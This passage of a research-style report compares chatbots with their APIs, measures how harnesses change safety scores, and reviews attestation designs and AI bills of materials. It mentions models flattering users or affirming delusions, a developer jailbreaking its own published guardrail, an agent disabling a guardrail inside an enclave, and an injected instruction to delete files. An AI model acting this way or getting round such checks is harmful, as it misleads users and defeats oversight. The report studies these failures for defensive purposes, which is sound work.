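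The copied prompts did affect scores. One cut GPT 5.3 Instant's HellaSwag score from 88.3% to 63.0%, although the real chatbot scored 91.3%. Another lowered Gemini 3 Flash Fast's AITA score from 85.8% to 55.9%, well below the chatbot's 66.8%. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date. An outsider evidently can't rebuild a chatbot by pasting a leaked prompt into the API, but the actual prompt may still explain part of the gap between the API and the chatbot.

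Copied prompts did better at reproducing the difference in consistency between runs. Two API runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% for the chatbots. For the five systems in the prompt test, the copied prompts lowered the API's rate from 97.2% to 95.4%.

Decoding settings made no clear difference to accuracy, and the amount of reasoning made a clear difference in only one of eight tests. But the researchers varied these settings only on BBQ and HellaSwag, where the gaps were already fairly small. The settings could still matter for AITA or WinoGrande.

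Wang and colleagues could not confirm that a chatbot and its API model used the same checkpoint, which is the study's main limitation. They matched the two by name and documentation. If a provider served different weights in the chatbot, or a more heavily quantized copy, part of the gap between the two would come from the weights. The researchers therefore don't attribute the gap to any one component.

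Researchers could tell whether a product runs the same weights as the bare model they tested if companies published commitments to the weights behind each access route, with evidence of what the servers had loaded. At present researchers can't even compare snapshot names, because the chatbot companies that Abraham and Bucknall checked don't disclose which snapshots they use.

### Delusional conversations in ChatGPT and the API

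Tests that ask single questions can't show behavior that builds up over a long conversation. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had the model Kimi K2 play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. They ran each of 14 opening messages on GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in ChatGPT and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Two research assistants marked every reply for four good behaviors, such as pushing back or referring the user to outside help, and four bad ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

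GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behavior per turn through the API as in ChatGPT, and it referred users to help 40 times as often in ChatGPT. GPT-5 differed less between the two and was slightly worse in ChatGPT.

No fixed correction could therefore turn an API result into a result for the product. GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behavior as GPT-5 in ChatGPT, but about six times as much through the API. Someone who had only the API results would have overestimated how much the newer model reduced bad behavior for ChatGPT's users.

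The GPT-4o result also differs from the nine benchmarks, where the API usually looked better. The difference may depend on what the provider has added and why. A safeguard for people in distress could improve these conversations without improving scores on a pronoun test.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 API results with those from the benchmark Spiral-Bench, which had tested the same endpoints in August. For GPT-5, the August test found roughly ten times as much bad behavior as good on these 14 openings, and the October test found about the reverse. GPT-4o's results were roughly the same on both dates, so a difference in method probably doesn't explain the change. The endpoint's name, gpt-5-chat-latest, suggests an alias, and OpenAI may have pointed it to new weights.

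The experiment is small, with 14 conversations per condition, and the two graders' overall scores for good and bad behavior correlated at only 0.52. The large difference for GPT-4o is probably real, since the main results held for each grader separately, but the small one for GPT-5 may not be. As with the nine benchmarks, the researchers had to assume that both routes used the same base model, an assumption they based here on what OpenAI's documentation implied.

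### Six models in three harnesses

An outsider can't take ChatGPT apart, but can build a harness around an API model and know exactly what it adds. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, did this with six models from February 2026 and scored 60,112 answers. The questions came from four safety benchmarks, on social bias, common falsehoods, sycophancy and knowing when to refuse. Each model answered directly and in three harnesses:

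- ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools, such as a calculator.
- The multi-agent harness has the same model, under a different prompt, criticize the first answer, which the model may then revise.
- Map-reduce has the model split the question into smaller ones, answer each separately and combine the answers.

Even in this experiment, it was hard to control which weights were used. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers because requests for Gemini 3 Pro had gone to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

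Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of the direct answers were safe. ReAct and the multi-agent harness each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The multi-agent harness looks harmless partly because its large effects on different tests cancel out. It lowered the score on BBQ, the bias test, by about 7.6 points and raised the score on TruthfulQA by 4.1. The critic seems to have made the models too cautious about bias. On BBQ questions where the passage contained the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. When Gringras prompted the critic to look harder for bias in a related test, the models replied more often that they couldn't tell.

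Much of the map-reduce loss seems to come from missing information. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, but the smaller questions hardly ever included the answer options. Gringras found signs of the options in 8 of 423 smaller questions, although half of the original questions in that sample had them. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing.

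Harnesses of the same type can also have different effects. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, has its own version of map-reduce, which shows the model the original question at every step. On the same 50 bias questions, DeepSeek V3.2's score fell 4 points with LangChain's version and 28 with Gringras's. A record that listed only "map-reduce" would not distinguish the two.

The sycophancy results show how differently models can react to the same harness:

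| Model (answers that resist the user's opinion, in %) | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |

Map-reduce raised the score by 0.4 points on average, but Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion far more often than Llama 4 when the models answered directly, but the two were almost equal in map-reduce.

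One possible reason is that the models split up the questions differently. Opus 4.6 repeated the user's political views or values in its smaller questions for about half of the items, while Llama 4 did so for about a quarter. Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion in 18.7% of cases where it had repeated these details and in 46.0% of the rest. Gringras noticed this pattern after the experiment and did not test it, so the explanation is tentative.

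Question format also affects how well results carry over, because few users give a chatbot multiple-choice questions. In a smaller experiment, Gringras asked matched questions with and without answer options. Resistance to sycophancy rose from 33.7% with options to 53.3% without them, and the best model changed from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open ones, so some of this difference may come from the scoring.

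Gringras's harnesses are simpler than most commercial products and don't include retrieval. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a harness can change a model's measured safety than evidence of how much any particular product changes it.

### Why no single percentage exists

Such results can't be summed up with one number, such as "the weights account for 80% of behavior". Gringras reports that the type of harness explained only 0.5% of the variance, a measure of how widely results spread around their mean. That doesn't mean the weights explained the rest, since the choice of model explained only 1.5% and the choice of benchmark 15.1%, while 77.6% remained unexplained.

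So much remains unexplained because Gringras analyzed single answers, each of which counts as either safe (1) or unsafe (0). Such answers vary a great deal even within one system. If half of them come from a system with a safe rate of p_1 and half from a system with a rate of p_2, and the mean of the two rates is p̄, then the difference between the systems explains this share of the variance:

((p_1 − p_2)/2)² / (p̄(1 − p̄))

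The rates are 0.759 for direct answers and 0.686 for map-reduce, so the harness's share of the variance is 0.0013/0.2005, or about 0.7%. A harness can therefore account for less than 1% of the variance even when it causes one more unsafe answer in every 14.

Working with average scores removes most of this noise, but the share still depends on what an experimenter chooses to compare. The average score of model m in configuration c can be written as

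y_mc = μ + α_m + β_c + γ_mc

where μ is the overall mean, α_m is the difference between the model's own mean and μ, and β_c is the same for the configuration. The last term, γ_mc, is the interaction. It captures how far a configuration suits one model better than another. To get the model's share of the variance, one squares all three kinds of terms, adds them up over every combination, and divides the total for α by the grand total.

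The sycophancy scores of Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 make a small example:

| | Direct | Map-reduce | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | 40.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | 20.4 |
| Mean | 30.0 | 31.0 | 30.5 |

The model means lie 10.1 points above and below the overall mean of 30.5, and the harness means lie 0.5 points above and below it. If these were the only effects, Opus 4.6 would score 30.5 + 10.1 − 0.5 = 40.1 when it answers directly. It scored 49.0, so its interaction term is 8.9, and the terms for the other three combinations have the same size. Over the four combinations, the squared effects add up to 408 for the model, 1 for the harness and 317 for the interaction. The model's share of the total is 408/726, or 56%.

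The same calculation with other entries from the sycophancy results gives very different shares:

| Models | Configurations | Model (%) | Harness (%) | Interaction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 | Direct and ReAct | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 | Direct and map-reduce | 56 | 0 | 44 |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 | Direct and map-reduce | 8 | 29 | 63 |

Within one experiment and one benchmark, the weights account for either nearly all of the variation in results or 8% of it, depending on which models and harnesses are compared. Their share is high when very different models run in similar harnesses, and low when similar models run in very different harnesses. Both calculations are correct, but neither measures a fixed property of the weights.

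The harness's effect also depends on the model. Map-reduce made Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so, and its average effect was almost zero. The 44% therefore comes from particular combinations of weights and harness, and there is no principled way to divide it between them.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, found the same dependence in an experiment with tighter control over the weights. They ran five open models on their own servers, so they knew which checkpoint produced each result. They tested every model three times in each of five harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on 107 medical tasks. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

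The shares varied with the task. For finding facts in long patient histories, the harness and the interaction together reached 40%. Even there, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness across all five models, though the harness mattered more across the three models in the main comparison.

### Average scores and single requests

In many tests, average scores depend more on the weights than on the rest of the system. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that across a large collection of agent benchmarks, the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. The calculation has no interaction term, so it would miss a harness that helps one model and harms another. But *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated that interaction and found it small, whichever combination of benchmark and harness the analysis left out. The two Claude models in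 Sturgeon and colleagues' tests also stayed ahead under every system prompt.

A company choosing between a strong model and a much weaker one can usually rely on scores for the bare models, but these scores are a poor guide when two models are close. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 2 to 4 points that papers often present as a meaningful advance between models.

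Wang, Zhao and Ding found that a harness often affects whether an agent finishes a task more than it affects the quality of the answers. They checked this on the two kinds of task that require a written answer. On questions the agent answered in every harness, its scores mostly differed by 2 to 6 points between harnesses, but the share of questions it answered at all differed by up to 54 points. In one harness, a model reached the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations, though the same model usually produced an answer in Codex or Claude Code.

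An average can also stay almost the same while many individual replies change. Gringras compared 46,354 pairs of answers, in which the same model answered the same question with and without a harness, and 14.8% of the pairs switched between passing and failing. Some of these switches are surely due to chance. In the chatbot study, about 3% of repeated API answers switched when nothing had changed, though that study used different questions and models.

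A single added part can decide the outcome of particular requests. Suppose a safety classifier blocks one request in a thousand and shows a standard refusal. It can change the product's average score by at most 0.1 points, which few benchmarks could detect, but every blocked request gets the same refusal whichever checkpoint the provider has loaded. Similarly, almost any competent model would have repeated the wrong fee from the bank's outdated price list. In other cases the outcome depends on both the weights and an added part. For example, harmless retrieved passages led some models to answer dangerous questions and left others almost unaffected.

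For a single reply, it is more useful to ask whether changing one part of the system would have changed the reply than to ask what share of it the weights account for. An investigator can test this with repeated ablations, like xAI's on Grok's prompt. More than one part can be decisive, so the parts' shares need not add up to 100%. To test a reply from last month, the investigator needs last month's version of every part, but a weight-lineage record identifies only the weights.

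## Proving which guardrail or software ran: two designs based on trusted hardware

An operator could keep a dated copy of every part of its system, but an investigator who didn't trust the operator would also need evidence that the servers were running those copies. Some processors can supply part of this evidence. They run a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the rest of the machine can't read or alter, and sign a statement, called an attestation, of which program they loaded. Phones use TEEs to protect fingerprint data and cryptographic keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing".

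### How remote attestation works

Suppose a company publishes a program f and claims that its server runs f. A customer sends input x and receives reply y. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the server can show that f produced y from x.

1. Load. The server loads f into an isolated area called an enclave. The hardware computes a hash of the program, the measurement m = H(f).
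2. Run. The program receives x and produces y. It may also use a secret input that the customer never sees.
3. Sign. The program hashes x and y together and passes the result to the hardware, which signs m and H(x ‖ y) with a key that the operator can't get at.
4. Check. The customer confirms that the signature leads back, through a chain of certificates, to the hardware maker or cloud provider. The customer also computes m from the published program, hashes x and y, and compares both values with those in the signed document.

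The hardware computed m itself, but it signs the second value without checking what it represents. The customer can accept that value as a hash of the real input and reply only because f is public and its code hashes exactly those two things. A program that reported a false reply would have different code and therefore a different m.

The measurement m covers only what the hardware loaded at the start, so it doesn't change if f later fetches a weights file, a prompt or a list of settings. A developer can extend the measurement to such a file by writing the file's hash into f and making f reject any file that doesn't match. If f contained the final commitment c_n from a weight-lineage record and rejected other weights, an attestation would show that the reply came from a program that had loaded the last checkpoint in the chain, which the record alone doesn't show.

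Customers have to trust whoever runs the hardware scheme. Jin and colleagues used Amazon's cloud, so their users must trust Amazon to measure programs correctly and keep its signing keys safe. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require this trust, but it takes far more computation. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* distinguishes the verifier, which checks the evidence, from the relying party, which acts on the result. A customer who uses a ready-made verifier, such as Google Cloud Attestation or Intel Trust Authority, has to trust that service too.

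### Proof-of-Guardrail

Many small developers now run AI agents on chat platforms and say that a guardrail, such as a safety classifier or a fact checker, screens every reply. Users can't tell whether this is true. A developer could settle the question by publishing the whole agent, but the system prompt and other parts may be trade secrets.

Jin and colleagues' solution is to publish the guardrail and hide the agent. They write a wrapper program f that contains the guardrail g and its configuration. The hardware loads and measures f. Only then does f take in the developer's agent A, as a secret input, and produce

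y = g(x, A)

All the agent's inputs and outputs pass through f, and its tool calls can too. Because the configuration is part of f, the measurement also covers settings such as a classifier's blocking threshold.

The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and answer messages. They ran the agent as a Telegram bot, and users could ask for the proof in the chat. The two guardrails they tried were Llama Guard 3, which classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which extracts factual claims from a reply and checks them by web search.

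| Task | In the enclave (ms) | Ordinary server (ms) | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 | 421 | 29.7% |
| Reply to the same messages | 2,828 | 2,050 | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 | 15,964 | 27.8% |
| Reply to the factual questions | 2,408 | 1,930 | 24.8% |

Signing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. Jin and colleagues give the average slowdown as 34%, which matches the first two rows, but all four rows average 30%. The times varied widely between messages, so these percentages are rough. Users of the fact checker already wait about 16 seconds without a proof, and the enclave adds about four and a half seconds.

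The enclave itself did little of the heavy computation because outside services ran the language models. Jin and colleagues attribute the delay to encryption and network proxies. The figures therefore don't show how much overhead there would be in running a large model inside a TEE.

The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 price of an ordinary one that could run the same agent. It cost more mainly because the enclave has to hold its whole operating system and all the guardrail's software in memory. A month of continuous use costs about $140 instead of $8, which might deter a hobbyist but probably not a business that gives financial advice.

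To test the proof, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the attestation 100 times and the reply 100 times. The check rejected every altered version, which shows that they implemented the hashes and signatures correctly. This is weak evidence of security against a capable attacker, who would leave the signed values alone and look for a way around the guardrail.

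### Why it is not a proof of safety

On the researchers' own test data, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. Loki caught 81% of false answers but also flagged 39% of correct ones. At these rates, about 46 of every 100 unsafe messages would get past Llama Guard 3, and the resulting replies could all carry valid attestations.

A dishonest developer can do better than chance because the guardrail has to be public for users to compute m. The developer can therefore test wordings against a private copy until one gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that jailbreaks its own guardrail and presents the proof alongside false advice. They warn against advertising the system as "proof-of-safety".

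Keeping the guardrail secret would make this harder for everyone except the developer. The hardware could still measure a secret program, but users would learn only whether it had changed, not what it did.

The agent might also attack the wrapper from inside, because it runs in the same enclave and the hardware hasn't measured it. If the agent can execute commands there, it might switch the guardrail off after the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts and similar text from the developer, so that the secret input contains no code to run. They also want researchers and users to agree on which guardrails count as good practice, since few users will read a chatbot's source code.

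### The reverse of a weight-lineage record

Unlike a weight-lineage record, Proof-of-Guardrail covers the code of the safety check but not the weights. Neither covers the system prompt. If xAI had run Grok behind such a wrapper in July 2025, the eleven obsolete lines would have entered with the secret input, and m would have stayed the same. A good guardrail might have blocked the antisemitic posts, and users could have confirmed that it was running, but they could not have learned that the instructions had changed.

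The proof doesn't show that a language model wrote the reply. A developer could load an "agent" that always returns the same advertisement, and the attestation would still be valid as long as the guardrail had checked the text.

In the experiments, the wrapper called the agent's model, GPT-5.1, through an outside API. The wrapper can verify that it has reached the genuine service, and its public code shows what it requested. It can't verify what the provider runs under that name, so it has to rely on the provider's claim, as any other customer does.

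The same is true of part of the guardrail. Llama Guard 3 is itself a language model with 8 billion weights, and the wrapper called it through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other hosts. So the attestation showed that the wrapper requested a verdict from Llama Guard 3 and acted on the answer, but not that Llama Guard 3's weights produced the verdict. This is a weakness because Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring suggests that companies hosting open models change what they serve.

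The developer could fix this by running the classifier inside the TEE on a larger machine, with the hash of its weights written into f. A weight-lineage record for Llama Guard would then also be useful, because it could trace the attested file back to its training. The main model is harder to cover this way, since a small developer who pays per request to use GPT-5.1 doesn't have its weights.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

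Apple has used attestation on a much larger scale since 2024. Its phones and computers handle some AI tasks themselves and send harder ones to servers that Apple calls Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found that a Mac proofread text locally but used PCC to summarize it. The device makes this choice without telling the user.

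Apple built PCC to protect privacy. It wanted people to be able to check that the servers use personal data only to answer the request and then delete it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the device enforces this:

1. Apple enters the measurements of all code that runs on the servers in a public log. Nobody can remove an entry without others noticing.
2. A server starts up and accepts only code that Apple has signed. It has no remote shell, and nobody can load further code while it runs.
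3. The user's device obtains a list of available servers with their attestations and compares the attested measurements with the log.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that passed this check can read it.
5. The server decrypts the request, computes the reply and deletes the data.

The device is both the verifier and the relying party, and it checks before it sends anything. In Jin and colleagues' design, the user must ask for a proof, which arrives with the reply. Most users will never ask, so an automatic check protects many more people.

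Apple also publishes the software images so that researchers can examine them. It promises to do this within 90 days of the log entry or when relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. Until then, devices may rely on software that outsiders haven't been able to study.

Outsiders can't rebuild the images from source code, and Apple publishes the source of only some security-critical parts. The flyingpenguin blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that nobody outside Apple can therefore confirm that the published source is what runs on the servers. The objection is correct, but researchers can still study the compiled program, which is what the log identifies. This is much slower than reading source code, because the machine code lacks the function names that help a reader follow it.

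### What the public log covers

Apple's four transparency commitments cover code, software images, research tools and rewards for researchers. None mentions the model's weights. Elsewhere in the post, Apple writes that "all code and model assets" have the same integrity protection on the server, so the server should detect tampering with a weights file. That protects the file from attackers, but it doesn't give outsiders a value to compare from month to month.

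Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a research kit that lets people run PCC software on a Mac, using "demonstration models" to answer questions. Researchers can therefore study the software around the production model without having the model itself.

| Part | Where it comes from | Does the public log fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and inference program | Apple's software image | Yes |
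| Weights | Model files, protected against tampering on the server | Apple's commitments don't say so |
| Prompt | The user's device sends it with the request | No |
| Choice of model, decoding settings | The user's device sends them with the request | No |
| Runtime settings | Apple can change them while a server is running | The code that reads them, but not every value |
| Safety filters | Apple's design post doesn't describe any | Any filter code on the server, but perhaps not its weights or thresholds |

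The answer in the prompt row depends on where the text comes from. Apple says the device builds the request, which consists of the prompt plus the desired model and settings. Instructions such as "summarize this email" may therefore come from the phone's own software, and an ordinary phone update could change them without a new entry in the PCC log. The server may also add text. If that text is part of the program, the log covers it, but if it arrives as a separate data file, the log covers it only to the extent that it covers the weights.

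The row on runtime settings comes from the table of contents of Apple's PCC Security Guide, as recorded by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents. One chapter covers "runtime-configurable properties and cloud-distributed assets", which manage a server's behavior after it has started. Another describes how PCC fetches data from servers outside its trust boundary without revealing which records it is fetching. This protects the user's privacy, but an attestation of the PCC server is not evidence that the fetched data is correct.

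Dittmar and colleagues found a case where Apple's servers behaved differently from the published code. A device includes a signed credential in its encrypted request, and the published code checks the signature. When the researchers overwrote the signature with zeros, the server still processed the request. This doesn't let strangers in, because the request also needs a valid one-time token. They concluded that the check exists but doesn't seem to be switched on. A setting may disable it, or the published source may differ from the compiled program. Devices refuse servers whose software isn't in the log, so the server's log entry was presumably valid throughout. A measurement identifies a program, but a setting may turn off some of the checks that program contains.

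They also had difficulty learning about the model. Apple offers no API for free-form questions, so they disabled a security feature on their own Mac and sent requests directly to the component that communicates with PCC. The model's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, was comparable to Apple's figure but lower. They concluded that the same model had answered from December 2025 to early March 2026, despite news of a new one in January. If the log had included a commitment to the production weights, anyone could have checked this by comparing two values.

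### PCC on Google's servers

*OpenPcc* (2026) raises a different objection to Apple's original design, which is that the operator and the root of trust are essentially the same party. Apple makes the chips, certifies them, writes the software and runs the servers, so a user who doubts Apple gains little from Apple's signature.

This changed in part on June 8, 2026, when Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google Cloud, with NVIDIA graphics chips and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the new servers handle the most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and tool use, with models that Apple built using technology from Google's Gemini family. Apple still uses its own servers, and InfoQ (2026) describes the move as an expansion, not a migration.

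For parts that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation now depends on at least two independent vendors. A false attestation would therefore require keys from more than one company or a fault in more than one company's hardware. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the fleet. But Apple alone still decides which software its devices accept, and the second vendor's signature doesn't show whether that software is any good.

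Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview and promised to publish all binaries for the new servers. Apple says its transparency guarantees cover everything from firmware to application code. As in 2024, it does not list weights, prompts or safety filters among the covered parts.

The more complicated the system, the easier it is to leave something out of the measurement. According to flyingpenguin, the security company Trail of Bits audited a comparable system at WhatsApp and found eight high-severity ways to pass attestation with an incomplete measurement. If that account is accurate, a valid signature can mislead users even when the hardware works as intended, because the signed value covers less than they assume.

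### Checking prompts, tools and single actions

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) try to cover the parts that both designs leave out. They consider agents from one organization that send requests to another. The receiving organization checks the caller's model, one pinned tool and a hash of its system prompt against approved versions before any agent acts on the request.

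They tested this with planned attacks on simulated organizations. Without the check, nothing stopped an attacker who swapped the model. When an attacker replaced the system prompt, the agent's model refused to comply in 27% of cases. When an attacker replaced the tool, the attack failed in 81% of cases. With the check, all three attacks failed every time.

These perfect results come from a simulation in which one process made all the comparisons and no hardware signed anything. Nguyen and Husain argue that a signature would have added nothing there, because no untrusted party produced the values. Between real organizations, the caller would produce them, and a dishonest caller could send the approved hash while using another prompt. It is also uncertain how much time hardware signing would add. ATI's checks together added about 174 microseconds per request, while Jin and colleagues needed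 more than 500 times as long to produce one hardware attestation.

The tool check identifies approved code by its module and function names, so it would also miss a change inside a function, like the one in postmark-mcp. A hash of the code would catch such a change.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) goes further and attests to each action. It is designed for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test environments that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up. For every user request, KNOX writes a policy that lists the expected sequence of tool calls, the permitted operations on the computer, the applicable regulations and the conditions for stopping. A monitor then compares each action with this policy and blocks any that don't fit. KNOX records every action and verdict in a hash chain, and the hardware signs the evidence so that several regulators can check it independently.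 The evidence also includes a hash of the model's weights, which a regulator could compare with the end of a weight-lineage record.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize product reviews and email the summary to a colleague. If one of the reviews contains a hidden instruction to delete files, the monitor blocks the deletion because it isn't in the policy. But if the email tool secretly adds a blind copy, as postmark-mcp did, the agent's call still matches the policy, so the monitor would probably allow it.

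Unlike ATI, KNOX ran on real hardware, an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip with TEE support. The attestations added less than 1% to the running time. KNOX is still a prototype, and it assumes that attackers can only plant text in outside sources and have no physical access to the machine. It uses another language model to judge whether an action complies with privacy law. The hardware can prove which verdict that model gave, but the verdict may be wrong, as Llama Guard's may be.

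A related approach, property attestation, proves a test result instead of a list of parts. An evaluation of the model runs inside a TEE, and the hardware signs the score together with the model's identity. Jin and colleagues mention PAL*M, which does this for large generative models, and Attestable Audits, which lets users confirm that the model they are talking to has passed a particular audit. Property attestation could supply the link between the evaluated and the served model that Abraham and Bucknall found missing at every provider. The developer would have to repeat the audit after a change, which is why Jin and colleagues consider a proven guardrail more flexible. Even a genuine signed score for the bare model could also be a poor guide to the chatbot built on it.

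## What inventories and laws require to be written down

A company that buys an AI product usually gets documents about it but no attestations. Governments and standards groups have begun to list what such documents should contain. Several of these lists grew out of an older practice in software security.

### Ingredient lists for software

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program, with their versions and suppliers. It is most useful when someone finds a flaw in a common library, because a company can search its SBOMs for the library's name instead of investigating every product it uses. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners revised the basic contents of an SBOM in July 2026, in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. Those contents apply to all software, but ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian partner,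 notes that AI systems may need additional elements.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which includes CISA, had proposed 50 such elements in its May guidance. Ten describe the SBOM document itself, and the other 40 cover the system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The guidance is voluntary, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

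Two formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, determine where a program can find each entry. SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) is a Linux Foundation project, and version 3.0.1 of its specification has an optional set of fields for AI and another for datasets (SPDX, 2024). CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security foundation. Ecma International adopted CycloneDX version 1.7 as *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), and OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) lists what a CycloneDX document about a model typically contains.

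| Part | G7 guidance | SPDX 3.0.1, AI and dataset fields | CycloneDX, according to OWASP's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the weights or model file | Version and download address required, hash optional | Identifier of the model repository, often with a commit hash |
| Training data | Ten elements, including a hash and the data's origin | A separate set of dataset fields | Datasets for training and testing |
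| System prompt | No element | No dedicated field | Prompt templates, which are a different thing |
| Retrieval sources | Databases, and connections to the web | A dataset entry, or free text | Not on the guide's list |
| Tools | Outside services, and "tools used by the AI system" | Free text on outside services | Software, and possibly agent workflows |
| Guardrails | Input and output filters, as examples of security controls | No dedicated field | Safety guardrails, listed with intended use |

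The system prompt is the clearest omission. SPDX has a dedicated field for the energy used to train a model, but none for the instructions the model receives with every request. The prompt templates in OWASP's guide are closer to the chat template than to the system prompt.

A supplier could still record the system prompt, because CycloneDX allows a component to be a configuration and SPDX accepts extra name-value pairs. But two suppliers might choose different names for the same entry, so a customer's software might not find it. A supplier could also leave the prompt out and still fill in every element that the G7 group recommends.

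### What an entry does and doesn't show

Once Koi had reported the malicious package behind the postmark-mcp theft, a company whose SBOMs included its agents' tools could have found out in minutes whether it was running an affected version. The SBOMs would not have exposed the theft, because a correct entry for version 1.0.16 looks as harmless as one for 1.0.15.

The entries for retrieval are less detailed. The bank's SBOM would list the database that holds its price lists. The G7 group asks for a hash of each dataset, but its examples are datasets for training, fine-tuning and evaluation, and it doesn't clearly extend this to a database that the system searches while it runs. The entry would probably have stayed the same when the employee uploaded last year's prices.

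The G7 list handles guardrails better. The entries for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would contain the same model hash, but an honest supplier would list different filters for them. A reader could then tell the two products apart but would not learn how strict the filters were. SPDX has a field for a decision threshold, but it records the threshold used to produce a published test score, and an operator can use a different one in the deployed system.

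All of this depends on the supplier's honesty and care, because the supplier declares the entries. The G7 list includes a digital signature, but a signed inventory can still be false. An inventory would have revealed Fable 5's hidden safeguard only if Anthropic had chosen to list it.

Sometimes the person writing an inventory doesn't have the facts either. If they can't get the model file, the G7 group says to enter the hash as "unknown". Any company that builds a product on another company's API is in this position. The bank fine-tuned an open model and can hash its own file, but if it had used GPT-5.1 through an API, its SBOM would have "unknown" in the field that would link it to a lineage record.

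*AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, an article by the law firm Foley, gives the example of a vendor that updates the model in a manufacturing inspection tool, which then begins to miss defects on a production line. The cause could be ordinary drift, corrupted training data, a tampered file or an outside service that the vendor never mentioned. Foley recommends contracts that require an inventory and a history of the model, but warns that a vendor's own statement may not be enough evidence in serious litigation or a forensic investigation.

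A valid weight-lineage record could supply or support about five of the 50 elements in the G7 guidance: the model's hash, the hash algorithm, the model's ancestry (which belongs in the model description), its training methods and the hash of its training data. It would make those entries much more reliable. The record would exceed what SPDX requires, since even a plain hash of the weights is optional in that format. It would also fit into a CycloneDX document as support for the model's pedigree. In all three cases, the record would not support the supplier's entries on prompts, tools and filters.

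Both formats are changing. SPDX (2026) released a test version of 3.1 in January. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes new fields for cloud services, including their deployment configuration, and lists AI agent security as future work. OWASP is also drafting an inventory for agents, *AgBOM with CycloneDX*.

CycloneDX announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026. A supplier will be able to record which tools an agent may call and where a person has to approve an action, and separately, what the agent did when someone observed it. Each claim will include the method behind it, the evidence, a degree of confidence and the name of whoever made it. An auditor who disagrees with a supplier will be able to add a conflicting claim to the same document. Recording a claim this way won't prove it, but readers will be able to see which claims rest on a test.

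### AIRS: an attempt to attach evidence

*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three pilot studies by researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The first study led them to distrust plain inventories. They designed a long one with ten categories, from training data to ethical considerations. They found that many entries relied on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, that filling in the form by hand would be unsustainable for large numbers of models, and that a complete form didn't mean anyone understood the security risks.

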